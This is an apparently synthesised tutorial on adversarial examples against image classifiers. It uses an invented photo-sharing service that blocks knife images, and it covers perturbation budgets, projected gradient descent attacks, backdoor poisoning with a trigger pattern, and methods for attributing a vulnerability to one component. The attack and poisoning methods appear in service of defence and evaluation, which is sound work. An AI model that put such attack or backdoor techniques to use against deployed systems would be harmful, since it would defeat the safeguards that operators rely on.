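# Adversarial Examples as Tools for Finding the Vulnerable Component of a Machine Learning System

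## Adversarial examples and the parts of a machine learning system

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built or chosen to make a machine learning system err, usually by slightly changing an input that the system handles correctly. The early cases involved spam filters. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two research groups showed in 2004 that such inputs existed for the filters' simple classifiers. The name came later, in research on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and changed them so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures in their illustration "ostrich".

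The alterations were small, but they were not random. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits, so heavy that a person could barely read them, about half of the pictures still got the right label. Alterations roughly a sixteenth as large, computed against a particular network, made that network mislabel every picture.

The running example is an invented photo-sharing service whose owner does not want pictures of knives on the site. When a user uploads a photo, a program shrinks it to a standard size. A classifier, trained on photos the company collected and labelled, then gives each of several hundred labels a score between 0 and 1. If the score for "knife" reaches 0.8, the service blocks the photo. A user uploads a photo of a knife, which scores 0.93 and is blocked. The user then changes the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to notice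 and uploads the photo again. This time it scores 0.31, and the service publishes it. The company now knows that its service can fail, and its engineers have to decide what to repair.

### The definition and the perturbation budget

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and x′ for the altered input. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

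d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change. The definition assumes that a change within the budget doesn't change the true label, so a different answer from the classifier must be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues add that usage varies. Many papers also require that the classifier label x correctly, and some count x′ whenever the classifier labels it differently from x. The stricter version is more useful for finding faults because the unaltered photo acts as a control. The system worked on x and failed on x′, and the only difference between them is small and known.

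The most common distance for images is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A standard budget is 8/255, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel of brightness 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance over all pixels together, and the L0 norm counts how many pixels changed. These norms lead to quite different attacks. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes one attack that changes a single pixel by any amount, and another that drops the requirement of closeness and covers part of the scene with a printed sticker, which makes a classifier label a banana "toaster".

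Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that the perturbation limit ε should be as large as possible without changing the true label, since its purpose is to establish the correct label for images that nobody has labelled. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that if ε exceeds half of the pixel range, an attacker can turn any photo into a uniform grey square, in which no classifier could be expected to detect a knife.

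### Wider uses of the term

Goodfellow, who coined the term while working on the 2013 paper, now prefers a broader meaning: any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if it didn't start from a clean original or the attack fails. His example is a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision model tagged only as "material". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also adopt the broad meaning in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arguing that what matters for security is that an adversary supplied the input.

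Language researchers used the term differently. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested models that answer questions about a paragraph by adding one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model correctly answered "John Elway", but switched to "Jeff Dean" after the added sentence said that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given and correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%. The reading models missed a difference that mattered to the answer, which is nearly the reverse of an image classifier's tendency to change its answer over a meaningless difference.

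A challenge set, or adversarial dataset, is a fixed collection of inputs built to expose one suspected weakness. Building one doesn't require a search against a particular model. In one version of their test, for example, Jia and Liang picked the added sentence at random from a list that people had checked. Challenge sets are good for showing which kinds of input cause errors. But the apple in its bag has no unaltered version to compare it with, so a failure on it lacks the control that a small perturbation provides.

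### Threat models

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, allowed actions and knowledge. Without one, a claim that a system resists attack has no definite meaning.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system makes any error. The user of the photo service, for example, only needs the knife to be classified as something else, such as an umbrella or a banana. A targeted attack has to cause one particular error, as when someone trying to enter a building must get a face-recognition system to identify them as a person who has access. Targeted attacks are harder, and a system can resist them while still being vulnerable to untargeted ones.

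The budget is only one part of what defines an attacker's options. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases: changes that no human could detect, changes that keep the content recognisable, inputs that merely look unsuspicious, inputs that must carry some payload, and inputs with no restriction. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate the result. A knife seller on the photo service also does not need invisible changes. For this reason Goodfellow calls the small-budget attack a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most practical security. Carlini and colleagues partly defend it. They accept that resistance to small changes does not imply resistance to realistic attackers, but argue that a system that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail when the attacker has more freedom.

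A white-box attacker has access to the whole system, including the classifier's internal parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and sometimes can't do even that. Goodfellow warns that authors use "black box" inconsistently, so it helps to specify the attacker's access in each case. Black-box attackers often build a substitute model, attack it, and rely on transfer, which is when an adversarial example built against one model also works on another. A company's own engineers have all the system's files, so they can run white-box attacks, which test the system more thoroughly.

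### Projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks on images are based on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses the loss, a number that is large when the classifier's scores are far from the correct label, and the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss. The procedure has four steps.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original photo.
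2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has left the budget, then return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where L is the loss, θ stands for the classifier's parameters, α is the step size and Π is the pulling back, or projection. The method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative; hence the name. For a targeted attack one lowers the loss for the wanted label instead. An older method, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step of size ε and stops.

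The extra rounds make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and it labelled 87.3% of the unaltered test photos correctly. They then attacked it with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, with the same network and budget each time. Any such figure is therefore an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the best possible attack.

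Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that PGD comes close to that best attack, at least among methods that rely on gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several photos, and the final losses were very similar. But PGD fails to find existing adversarial examples when a system's gradients don't lead the search toward them, a condition called gradient masking. Evaluators now tend to run several attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, measures robustness with AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks, two of which are variants of PGD.

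### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. It depends on which photos count as attempts. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, the twenty-step attack succeeds on 54.2% of all test photos, but that figure includes photos the network got wrong before the attack. If only the photos the network first labelled correctly count, the rate is about 48%, assuming the attack corrects none of the original mistakes.

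Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in general terms in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using attacks on language models as their example, that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity under compatible threat models and the test for success measures what it should. For example, the success rate depends on whether the attacker gets one try or several, with the best one counted.

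Whether an attack on the photo service counts as a success depends on which part of the system an engineer checks. Suppose an altered photo lowers the "knife" score from 0.93 to 0.70, but "knife" is still the highest-scoring label. An engineer who checks only the classifier would record a failed attack, because the label is still correct. But the service publishes the photo because 0.70 is below the 0.8 threshold, so an engineer who checks the website would record a successful attack.

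### Attacks at test time and poisoning

PGD changes only the input and leaves the classifier as it is. NIST classifies such attacks as evasion, as distinct from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training. An attacker could poison the photo service by adding a few hundred knife photos labeled "spoon" to the company's training data. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker changes both the training data and the input, adding a pattern such as a small yellow square to some training photos and later to a photo they want to get past the classifier.

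The distinction is based only on when the attacker acts, so it doesn't show where the weakness came from. A user who alters a photo today may be exploiting a weakness that the classifier learned from its training photos years ago, even though nobody tampered with those photos.

### The components of the photo service

For the purpose of finding faults, a component is any part of the system that an engineer can change while holding the rest fixed. The photo service has at least seven components, and a fault in any of them could have let the knife through.

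| Component | In the photo service | A fault that would let the altered knife through |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The collected photos and their labels | Most knives lie on kitchen counters, so the grain of the counter predicts "knife" about as well as the blade does |
| Architecture | The type, number and width of the network's layers | The network is too small to separate knives from other objects with room to spare |
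| Training procedure | The loss, the number of passes over the photos, any added adversarial examples | Training rewarded correct labels on unaltered photos and nothing else |
| Random seed | The number that sets the starting weights and the order of the photos | This run happened to leave this photo close to the boundary between two labels |
| Weights | The parameters that the classifier holds after training | A few weights let a faint stripe pattern outweigh the outline of the blade |
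| Resizer | The program that shrinks each upload | It computes the small picture from only some of the original pixels, so changes to those pixels dominate the result |
| Decision rule | The threshold of 0.8 | The threshold is so high that a modest drop in score releases the photo |

The rows overlap because, on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, the first four components determine the weights. A fault in the data therefore reaches the website through the weights, and an engineer who finds a bad weight may have found only an effect of bad data. The resizer also complicates the budget, because the user's change has one size in the uploaded photo and another in the small picture that reaches the classifier.

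Researchers have disagreed from the start about what makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered images also fooled networks with different layers, different starting weights or entirely separate training data, and concluded that overfitting to one model or training set could not fully explain the vulnerability. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the early explanations, which had centred on nonlinearity and overfitting, and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Mądry and colleagues made networks much more resistant by changing the training procedure, provided the networks were large enough. More than a decade after Szegedy's paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the field has struggled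 even to understand fully why these vulnerabilities exist.

The engineers at the photo service have less evidence than any of them, only two nearly identical photos and their scores, 0.93 and 0.31. Every row of the table is consistent with those scores, and so are most combinations of rows. Blaming one component means claiming that the attack would have failed if that component had been different. A single successful attack can't establish this, because it doesn't show what happens when the component is changed.

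## What it means to call one component vulnerable

Suppose an engineer at the photo service reports that the classifier is the vulnerable component. Colleagues could take this to mean that the attack entered the system at the classifier, that the classifier was the first part to compute something wrong, that the weakness exists because of the classifier, or that changing the classifier would stop the attack. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and for the altered knife photo, each could be true of a different component.

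The attack enters through the resizer, which receives the upload first. Suppose the resizer works properly and produces a small picture in which anyone would still recognise a knife. The first error then occurs inside the classifier, where a few weights react to a faint stripe pattern and lower the "knife" score. Training produced those weights because most knives in the company's photos lay on kitchen counters, and the stripes disturb the grain of the counter. The weakness therefore originated in the training data. The company may not be able to collect thousands of new knife photos, but it could instead repair the service by changing the training procedure to include adversarial examples, as Mądry and colleagues did on CIFAR-10.

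The engineers can easily find the entry point because they know the order in which their programs run. Finding the first error is harder because they need to know what the correct intermediate result would have been. They can compare the resizer's output with the picture a reliable resizer would produce, but nobody has specified what the values inside a neural network should be.

In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate their repair method, SHARPEN, on a network with a backdoor. They give the same input, containing the attacker's trigger, to this network and to a clean one, and estimate how much each internal unit contributes to the output in each network. They first pick the layers where the contributions differ most, then the units that differ most within those layers. A separate search adjusts the parameters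 of those units until the attack rarely succeeds. The attacker introduced the weakness through the training data, but SHARPEN repairs it by changing the units, so a successful repair in one component doesn't prove that the weakness began there.

### Measuring a component's share by a swap

Engineers can put a number on the claim about repair. Let V be the attack success rate of the whole system. They replace one component with a reference version, leave everything else as it was, and measure V again. The component's share is the difference:

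share = V(system) − V(system with that component replaced by the reference).

The share depends heavily on the reference. If the engineers replace the threshold of 0.8 with a threshold of 0, the service blocks every photo, so no attack succeeds and the threshold gets the largest possible share, but the service is useless. Sun and colleagues guard against this by accepting a repair only if it also keeps accuracy on ordinary inputs within a set tolerance of the original, and a swap needs the same condition.

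A reference can also be too similar to the original. An ordinary image classifier from another company would probably have adversarial examples too. If the engineers swap it in and search for new attacks, they may find a share near zero even though their own classifier is easy to fool. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives a comparable example from law, in which a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash. A court could judge the belt a cause of the death if it was weaker than the legal standard, but would blame the circumstances of the crash if the belt met that standard. Choosing a reference likewise means deciding how good a component ought to have been.

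A swap can also test a claim about origin, but only if the engineers replace something that shaped the weights, such as the training data, and retrain the model. A swap doesn't show where the attack entered or which part first went wrong. For example, a new filter in front of the classifier might stop the attack even though the classifier is the part that first goes wrong.

### Two weaknesses at once

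Replacing one component at a time can mislead when two components are involved. The following two cases use invented numbers. In both, the engineers suspect the resizer and the classifier, and they have 100 unaltered knife photos that the service blocks. They replace each component alone and then both together, searching for a new attack on every photo each time.

| Resizer | Classifier | Attack success, Case A | Attack success, Case B |
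|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 80% | 80% |
| Reference | Original | 20% | 78% |
| Original | Reference | 20% | 78% |
| Reference | Reference | 15% | 10% |

In Case A, each swap alone lowers attack success by 60 points. These reductions add up to 120 points, more than the original 80, and replacing both components lowers success by only 65. This happens when most attacks need both weaknesses, so removing either one stops them. The resizer lets a few pixels dominate the resized image, and the classifier overreacts to the pattern those pixels form.

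In Case B, replacing either component alone lowers attack success by 2 points, so an engineer who tried them one at a time would probably conclude that neither is vulnerable. Replacing both lowers it by 70 points. The attacker can succeed through either component, so when the engineers fix one, the new search finds an attack through the other.

The interaction is the drop from replacing both components minus the sum of the two single drops. It is 65 − 120 = −55 points in Case A and 70 − 4 = 66 points in Case B. If no swap makes a previously safe photo vulnerable, the interaction equals the number of photos that get through as long as either weakness remains, minus the number that get through only when both are present. At least 55 photos in Case A therefore get through only when both weaknesses are present, and at least 66 in Case B get through with just one of the two. An interaction of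 zero could mean that there are no photos of these two kinds, or that there are 30 of each and they cancel out.

### Shapley shares

Shares that add up to 120 or 4 are awkward to report when the total drop is 65 or 70. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members, produces shares that add up to the total drop. To compute it, the engineers replace the components one after another, record how much each replacement lowers attack success, and average each component's figure over all possible orders.

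Two components can be replaced in only two orders. In Case A, replacing the resizer first lowers success from 80% to 20%, a drop of 60 points. Replacing it second lowers success from 20% to 15%, a drop of 5 points. The resizer's average is 32.5 points, and the classifier's average is the same. In Case B, replacing the resizer lowers success by 2 points if it goes first and 68 points if it goes second. Its average is 35 points, and so is the classifier's.

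For n components, write D(T) for the drop in attack success after replacing every component in a set T. The Shapley share of component i is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [D(T ∪ {i}) − D(T)] / C(n − 1, |T|),

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, and C(n − 1, |T|) counts the sets of the same size as T. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, list the properties that make this formula attractive. The shares add up to the total. A component that never makes a difference gets zero, and two components that are interchangeable in every combination get equal shares. If someone adds two performance measures together, the shares add too. No other formula has all these properties.

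The same properties explain why the averaging hides the results of the single swaps. The resizer and the classifier are interchangeable in both tables, so each gets half of the total drop, whether the single swaps give 20%, as in Case A, or 78%, as in Case B. In general, when there are two components, each one's Shapley share equals its single drop plus half the interaction.

A manager who saw only the shares, 32.5 and 35, would think the two cases were nearly the same and might expect a new resizer to remove about half of the problem. In Case A it would remove 60 of the 65 points, so the company could replace only the cheaper component. In Case B it would remove only 2 points, and the money would be wasted unless the company also replaced the classifier. With two components, a report can easily include all four success rates, which contain all the information in the shares and more.

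With many components, reporting the result for every combination becomes impractical. The seven components of the photo service already have 128 combinations of original and reference versions, and many of them require training a new network. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the shares for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, by sampling random orders. A filter is a group of units that all respond to the same pattern, each at a different place in the image. They never retrained the network, because even brief retraining for each combination would have taken too much computation. Instead, they removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, and this fixed output served as the reference version.

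Most of their filters had shares close to zero. When they removed the ten with the largest shares in accuracy, the network's accuracy fell from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty filters at random made no difference. They report that the method can also identify the filters most responsible for vulnerability to adversarial attacks, and propose removing these as a quick repair. But they compute the shares on a finished network, so a large share doesn't explain why training produced such a filter.

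### Necessary and sufficient causes

The swaps described so far remove a weakness from the original system, which tests whether the weakness was necessary. The engineers can also start from the system with both reference components and put one original component back, which tests whether its weakness is sufficient. Putting the old resizer back raises attack success from 15% to 20% in Case A and from 10% to 78% in Case B. Each weakness in Case A is thus close to necessary but far from sufficient, while the reverse is true in Case B. For two components, the Shapley share is the average of the changes in attack success measured by the two tests.

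Philosophers and computer scientists know these patterns from the study of actual causation, which concerns the causes of one particular event. Attack success rates summarize many photos, so the comparison applies to each photo separately. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. In one version, the fire needs both the lightning and the match. Each passes the "but-for" test that courts use, because the forest would not have burned without it. In the other version, either one is enough to start the fire, so neither passes the test, yet it seems absurd to conclude that the fire had no cause.

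The definition that Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, first published in 2001 avoids that conclusion. It has three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some permitted set of circumstances, the outcome would have depended on the cause.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, such as the arsonist sneezing as he drops the match.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which circumstances to permit. The 2001 version lets the analyst imagine, with some restrictions, that the arsonist did not use his match. The lightning then determines whether the forest burns, so it is a cause, and by the same argument so is the match. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets the analyst hold other facts as they actually were but not change them. Under that version, the lightning and the match are together the cause, and neither is a cause by itself.

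When a knife photo can get through by either weakness, as most do in Case B, the 2001 definition makes the resizer and the classifier each a cause, while the 2015 definition makes the pair the cause. The definitions agree on a photo that needs both weaknesses. Halpern proves that anything passing the but-for test counts as a cause under all three versions he compares, so the choice of definition matters only when no single swap stops the attack. Researchers still disagree about which definition is right. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts twelve formal definitions and argues for one that differs from Halpern's. Engineers don't need to settle the question, because they have to replace both components to stop a photo that can get through by either weakness.

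The but-for test also fails when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but without her throw, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern still counts Suzy's throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Similarly, a user of the photo service might get a photo through by exploiting the resizer, but would have found a way past the classifier if the resizer had been sound. The resizer caused this photo to be published, but replacing it would not stop that user.

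All of these definitions work within a model, which is a list of variables and rules for how they affect each other. Halpern points out that two reasonable models of the same event can give different causes, and that a model with no variable for smoking can't show that smoking caused a cancer. The engineers' list of components is such a model. If they leave out the random seed, swapping the listed components won't reveal that an unlucky training run was to blame.

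### Degree of responsibility

Something either is or isn't a cause, but Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* also gives each cause a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Something that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, because any of them could have reversed the result by switching. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

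A photo that needs both weaknesses gives the resizer and the classifier degree 1 each. A photo that gets through by either gives them 1/2 each. The degree thus separates two patterns that the Shapley shares barely distinguished. For a given component, k + 1 is the smallest number of replacements, including its own, that would make the attack fail with its replacement as the deciding one. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance, since a system can survive the failure of any one part if no part has degree 1 for its success. In the photo service the outcome is the attacker's success, so the degree measures the attack's fault tolerance. A degree of 1/2 is bad for the company because the attack will still succeed after any single repair.

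The measure also does not reflect how many causes had to act together. Chockler and Halpern note that the only voter in a 1–0 election and each supporter of the winner in a 100–99 election all have degree 1, although the supporters in the larger election might feel that they share the responsibility. They suggest that the Shapley value might distinguish the two cases. Similarly, if an attack needs several weaknesses together, each has degree 1 whether there are two or ten, but its Shapley share would be a half with two and a tenth with ten.

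Before any swap, the engineers don't know which pattern applies. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believes. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that the resizer is irrelevant, that either weakness alone is enough for the attack, and that the attack needs both. The resizer's degree of blame is then (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/2. This number reflects the engineers' beliefs, and one well-chosen swap could change it.

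### Attack attribution and model parsing

Some researchers use "attribution" for a different task, working out who or what produced an adversarial example. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, hope this could help identify attackers and hold them accountable, as analysts of computer break-ins already try to do. They attacked pictures with three methods, using three networks, and trained a separate network to tell the results apart. For attacks limited by the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, it identified the right method 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It also often identified which network the attacker had used. It was less reliable at recovering the attack's settings, and for one method, DeepFool, it did no better than chance on those pictures. Dotter and colleagues could not rule out that this separate network relied partly on the size of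 the perturbations.

In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) focus on the network and try to infer its attributes from attacks on it, a task they call model parsing. They built 135 networks that differed in architecture, filter size, the function each unit applies to its input, and the share of weights set to zero, then trained a small network, the parser, to recover these attributes from attacks. In tests with one architecture, where each of the three remaining attributes had three possible values, average accuracy for PGD attacks was 95% when the parser received the exact perturbation and 67% when it received only the altered picture. For Square, an attack that searches at random and doesn't use gradients, accuracy was only 44% even with the exact perturbation. Accuracy also fell sharply when the attacks targeted an architecture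 the parser had not seen in training.

A parser identifies the network on which the attacker built the perturbation. That network may belong to someone else, so even a perfect parser would not find the fault in the photo service. Yao and colleagues also test their parser on transfer attacks, trying to recover the attributes of the attacker's original model. If the user who altered the knife photo worked on a substitute model at home, the parser might correctly report the size of the substitute's filters. The engineers would learn something about how the user works, but they would still have to run swaps on their own system to find what to repair.

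## The causal assumptions behind swapping components

Suppose the engineers at the photo service install a new resizer and attack success falls. By the swap formula, the size of the fall is the resizer's share of the vulnerability. To conclude that the old resizer caused the difference, however, they have to assume that

1. the swap changed the resizer and nothing else,
2. the new resizer is a well-defined reference version,
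3. the threat model stayed the same,
4. the attack was equally strong before and after, and
5. the result holds for other attacks and other photos.

### Replayed and re-optimised attacks

After swapping a component, the engineers first have to decide whether to replay the attack or re-optimise it. They can reuse the altered photos they made against the old system, which is a replayed attack, or search for new alterations against the changed system, which is a re-optimised attack.

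Reusing old adversarial examples after a component swap can give very different results from generating new ones. In a hypothetical test, engineers take 100 knife photos that a service blocks and run PGD against the service with its old resizer. The service publishes 90 of the altered photos. The engineers then install a new resizer and upload the same 100 altered photos, and the service publishes only 10. When they run PGD again, this time through the new resizer, the service publishes 85.

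Write S(a, b) for the success rate on system b of photos altered against system a. Then

replayed share = S(old, old) − S(old, new) = 90 − 10 = 80 points,

re-optimised share = S(old, old) − S(new, new) = 90 − 85 = 5 points.

The replayed share measures how many of those particular uploads the new resizer would have blocked, so it is the right figure for explaining what has already happened. It also suits files that people pass around without altering them again. The re-optimised share measures how much safer the service would be against a user who adjusts to the new resizer. A manager deciding whether to buy the resizer therefore needs the re-optimised figure of 5, and could be badly misled by the replayed figure of 80.

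A published defence, a change intended to make a system resist attack, had much the same history. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put a random resizer in front of Inception-v3 and other image classifiers. The resizer enlarged each picture by a random amount and then added a border of random widths. They attacked 5,000 photos with the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change, measured by L2, that makes a network err. Accuracy on the altered photos was 0% without the resizer and 96.9% when they replayed the same photos through it.

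A few months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-optimised the attack by averaging the gradient over many random resizings. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the photo all ten times. They used an L∞ budget of about 8 on the 0–255 scale, so their result is not strictly comparable with the 96.9%. Xie and colleagues' own L∞ results are more comparable. With the fast gradient sign method and a larger budget of 10, accuracy was 52.4% on replay and 32.8% when they optimised the attack against 21 chosen resizings.

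Replay can also make a change look like a repair when it fixes nothing. In another test, Xie and colleagues enlarged pictures from 330 to 331 pixels a side, and accuracy under the replayed Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. The original size was hardly the fault; accuracy rose because the alterations fitted one exact picture size and stopped working at any other. Engineers can control for this with a placebo swap, installing a resizer that differs from the old one but is no better. If replayed success falls from 90% to 12% with the placebo and to 10% with the new resizer, nearly all of the new resizer's 80-point drop comes from disturbing the old alterations.

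### Changing only the named component

One change to a system often requires another. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-step scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary PGD can't take small steps on ones and zeros, so the developers built a special attack and used it for adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with a better attack. A network with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding had 47% accuracy.

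The network with the encoding did 17 points worse, but the developers had also changed its training procedure. They trained it against their special attack, which was weaker than PGD on ordinary pixels, and Athalye and colleagues blame that weakness for the result. They also tested the encoding without adversarial training. It brought no measurable improvement over a standard network, and accuracy was 1% at half the budget.

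*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in other work. Many developers claim that their defence adds to the benefit of adversarial training, but many of the combinations are less robust than adversarial training alone, because a network trained on weak attacks does not learn to resist strong ones.

In the photo service, the most likely side effect of replacing the resizer is a change in the scores of unaltered photos. The classifier learned from pictures that the old resizer produced. If the new one makes them slightly softer, all "knife" scores might fall by 0.05, and a photo that used to score 0.83 would get through even without an attacker. The engineers can check for this by running unaltered photos through both versions. Xie and colleagues ran this check and found that Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 100%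 to 97.3% on photos they had chosen because the network labelled them correctly.

Carlini and colleagues recommend a further check for defences that come with side adjustments. The tester removes the defensive part, keeps the adjustments, and attacks the result. If the attack still fails, the adjustments are probably interfering with it, and the failure should not be attributed to the defensive part.

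Swapping components assumes that the system divides into parts. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes a way to troubleshoot systems made of several learned components, in which paid workers correct one component's output by hand and others then judge the output of the whole system. The method requires components with clearly defined inputs and outputs that people can interpret. People can interpret a resized photo, for example, but generally not the values inside a neural network.

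### A well-defined reference version

Many programs could count as "a better resizer", and the credit assigned to the preprocessing stage depends on which one is used. Besides random resizing, Xie and colleagues tried random changes of brightness, which the networks had already been exposed to in training. Under the same replayed Carlini–Wagner attack on Inception-v3, accuracy rose from 0% to 34.5% with random brightness and to 96.9% with random resizing and padding. An engineer who had chosen random brightness as the reference would have assigned the preprocessing stage about a third as much credit.

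A random component adds another difficulty, because each run produces a different system. Xie and colleagues count 12,528 possible combinations of size and border for a single image. The engineers need a rule for when an attack counts as successful if the same photo causes an error on some runs and not on others. Athalye and colleagues required ten errors out of ten, which made the attacker's task harder and so strengthened their claim that the defence failed. A photo service might instead count a single error as a success, since publishing the photo once is enough to do the harm.

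The engineers can mostly fix this by writing down the exact version of the reference, its settings and the rule for success before attacking anything. If two or three versions seem equally reasonable, they run the swap with each and report the range of results.

### The same threat model before and after

Chouldechova and colleagues compare a common mistake in testing to a medical trial that measures three-year survival under the old treatment but two-year survival under the new one. The two percentages measure different things, and enrolling more patients doesn't fix that. A swap experiment has the same problem if the attacker's budget, knowledge or number of tries changes along with the component.

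The number of tries matters most when the swap introduces randomness. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an input with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. With an ordinary resizer, a user gains nothing by uploading the same file 392 times, because the score is the same every time, but a random resizer can produce a different score for each upload. A test with one upload per photo would therefore overstate how well the random resizer works against a user who keeps trying.

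The attacker's knowledge can also change in a less obvious way. Xie and colleagues found that Inception-v3's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 96.9% when the attacker did not know about the random resizer, 97.4% when the attacker prepared for a single combination of size and border, and 62.9% when the attacker prepared for 21 combinations. They did not test an attacker who prepared for all 12,528, which they called computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reply that limiting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, because a defence is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

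If the engineers give their attacker the old resizer's source code but only a description of the new one, part of the measured share comes from keeping the new code secret. Carlini and colleagues allow defenders to keep secrets that are easy to replace and that an attacker can't extract by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for each upload meet both conditions, but a fixed random pattern added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

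### The attack as a measuring instrument

A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed attack could mean either that there is none or that the attack was too weak to find one.

Let V be the share of photos for which an adversarial example exists within the budget, and let m be the share for which one exists but the attack misses it. The engineers observe V − m. When they subtract the observed rate after a swap from the rate before it, they get

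measured share = true share + (m_after − m_before).

The fourth assumption is that the two values of m are equal. If the attack misses 5% of the photos both times, the errors cancel. But if the new resizer interferes with the search so that the attack misses 60%, the engineers overestimate the resizer's benefit by 55 points.

Running the attack with the same settings before and after a swap doesn't guarantee that it works equally well both times. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports tests with a reduced version of AutoAttack. To save computation, the researchers dropped one of its four attacks, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test photos. They concede that the reduced attack misses some borderline photos, but note that all their models faced the same settings. That is enough if the attack misses about as many photos on each model. A change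 that merely slows the attack down would make it miss more photos in 40 steps, which would look like added robustness.

The test for success can go wrong too. On the photo service anyone can see whether a photo appears, but in many systems a second program, the judge, decides whether an output counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected rate as

measured success = t · α + f · (1 − α),

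where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. They give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because its errors fall differently, it reports about 60% for one system and 46% for the other. A swap that changed only the style of the outputs could thus produce a share of 14 points out of nothing. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system.

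### Gradient masking

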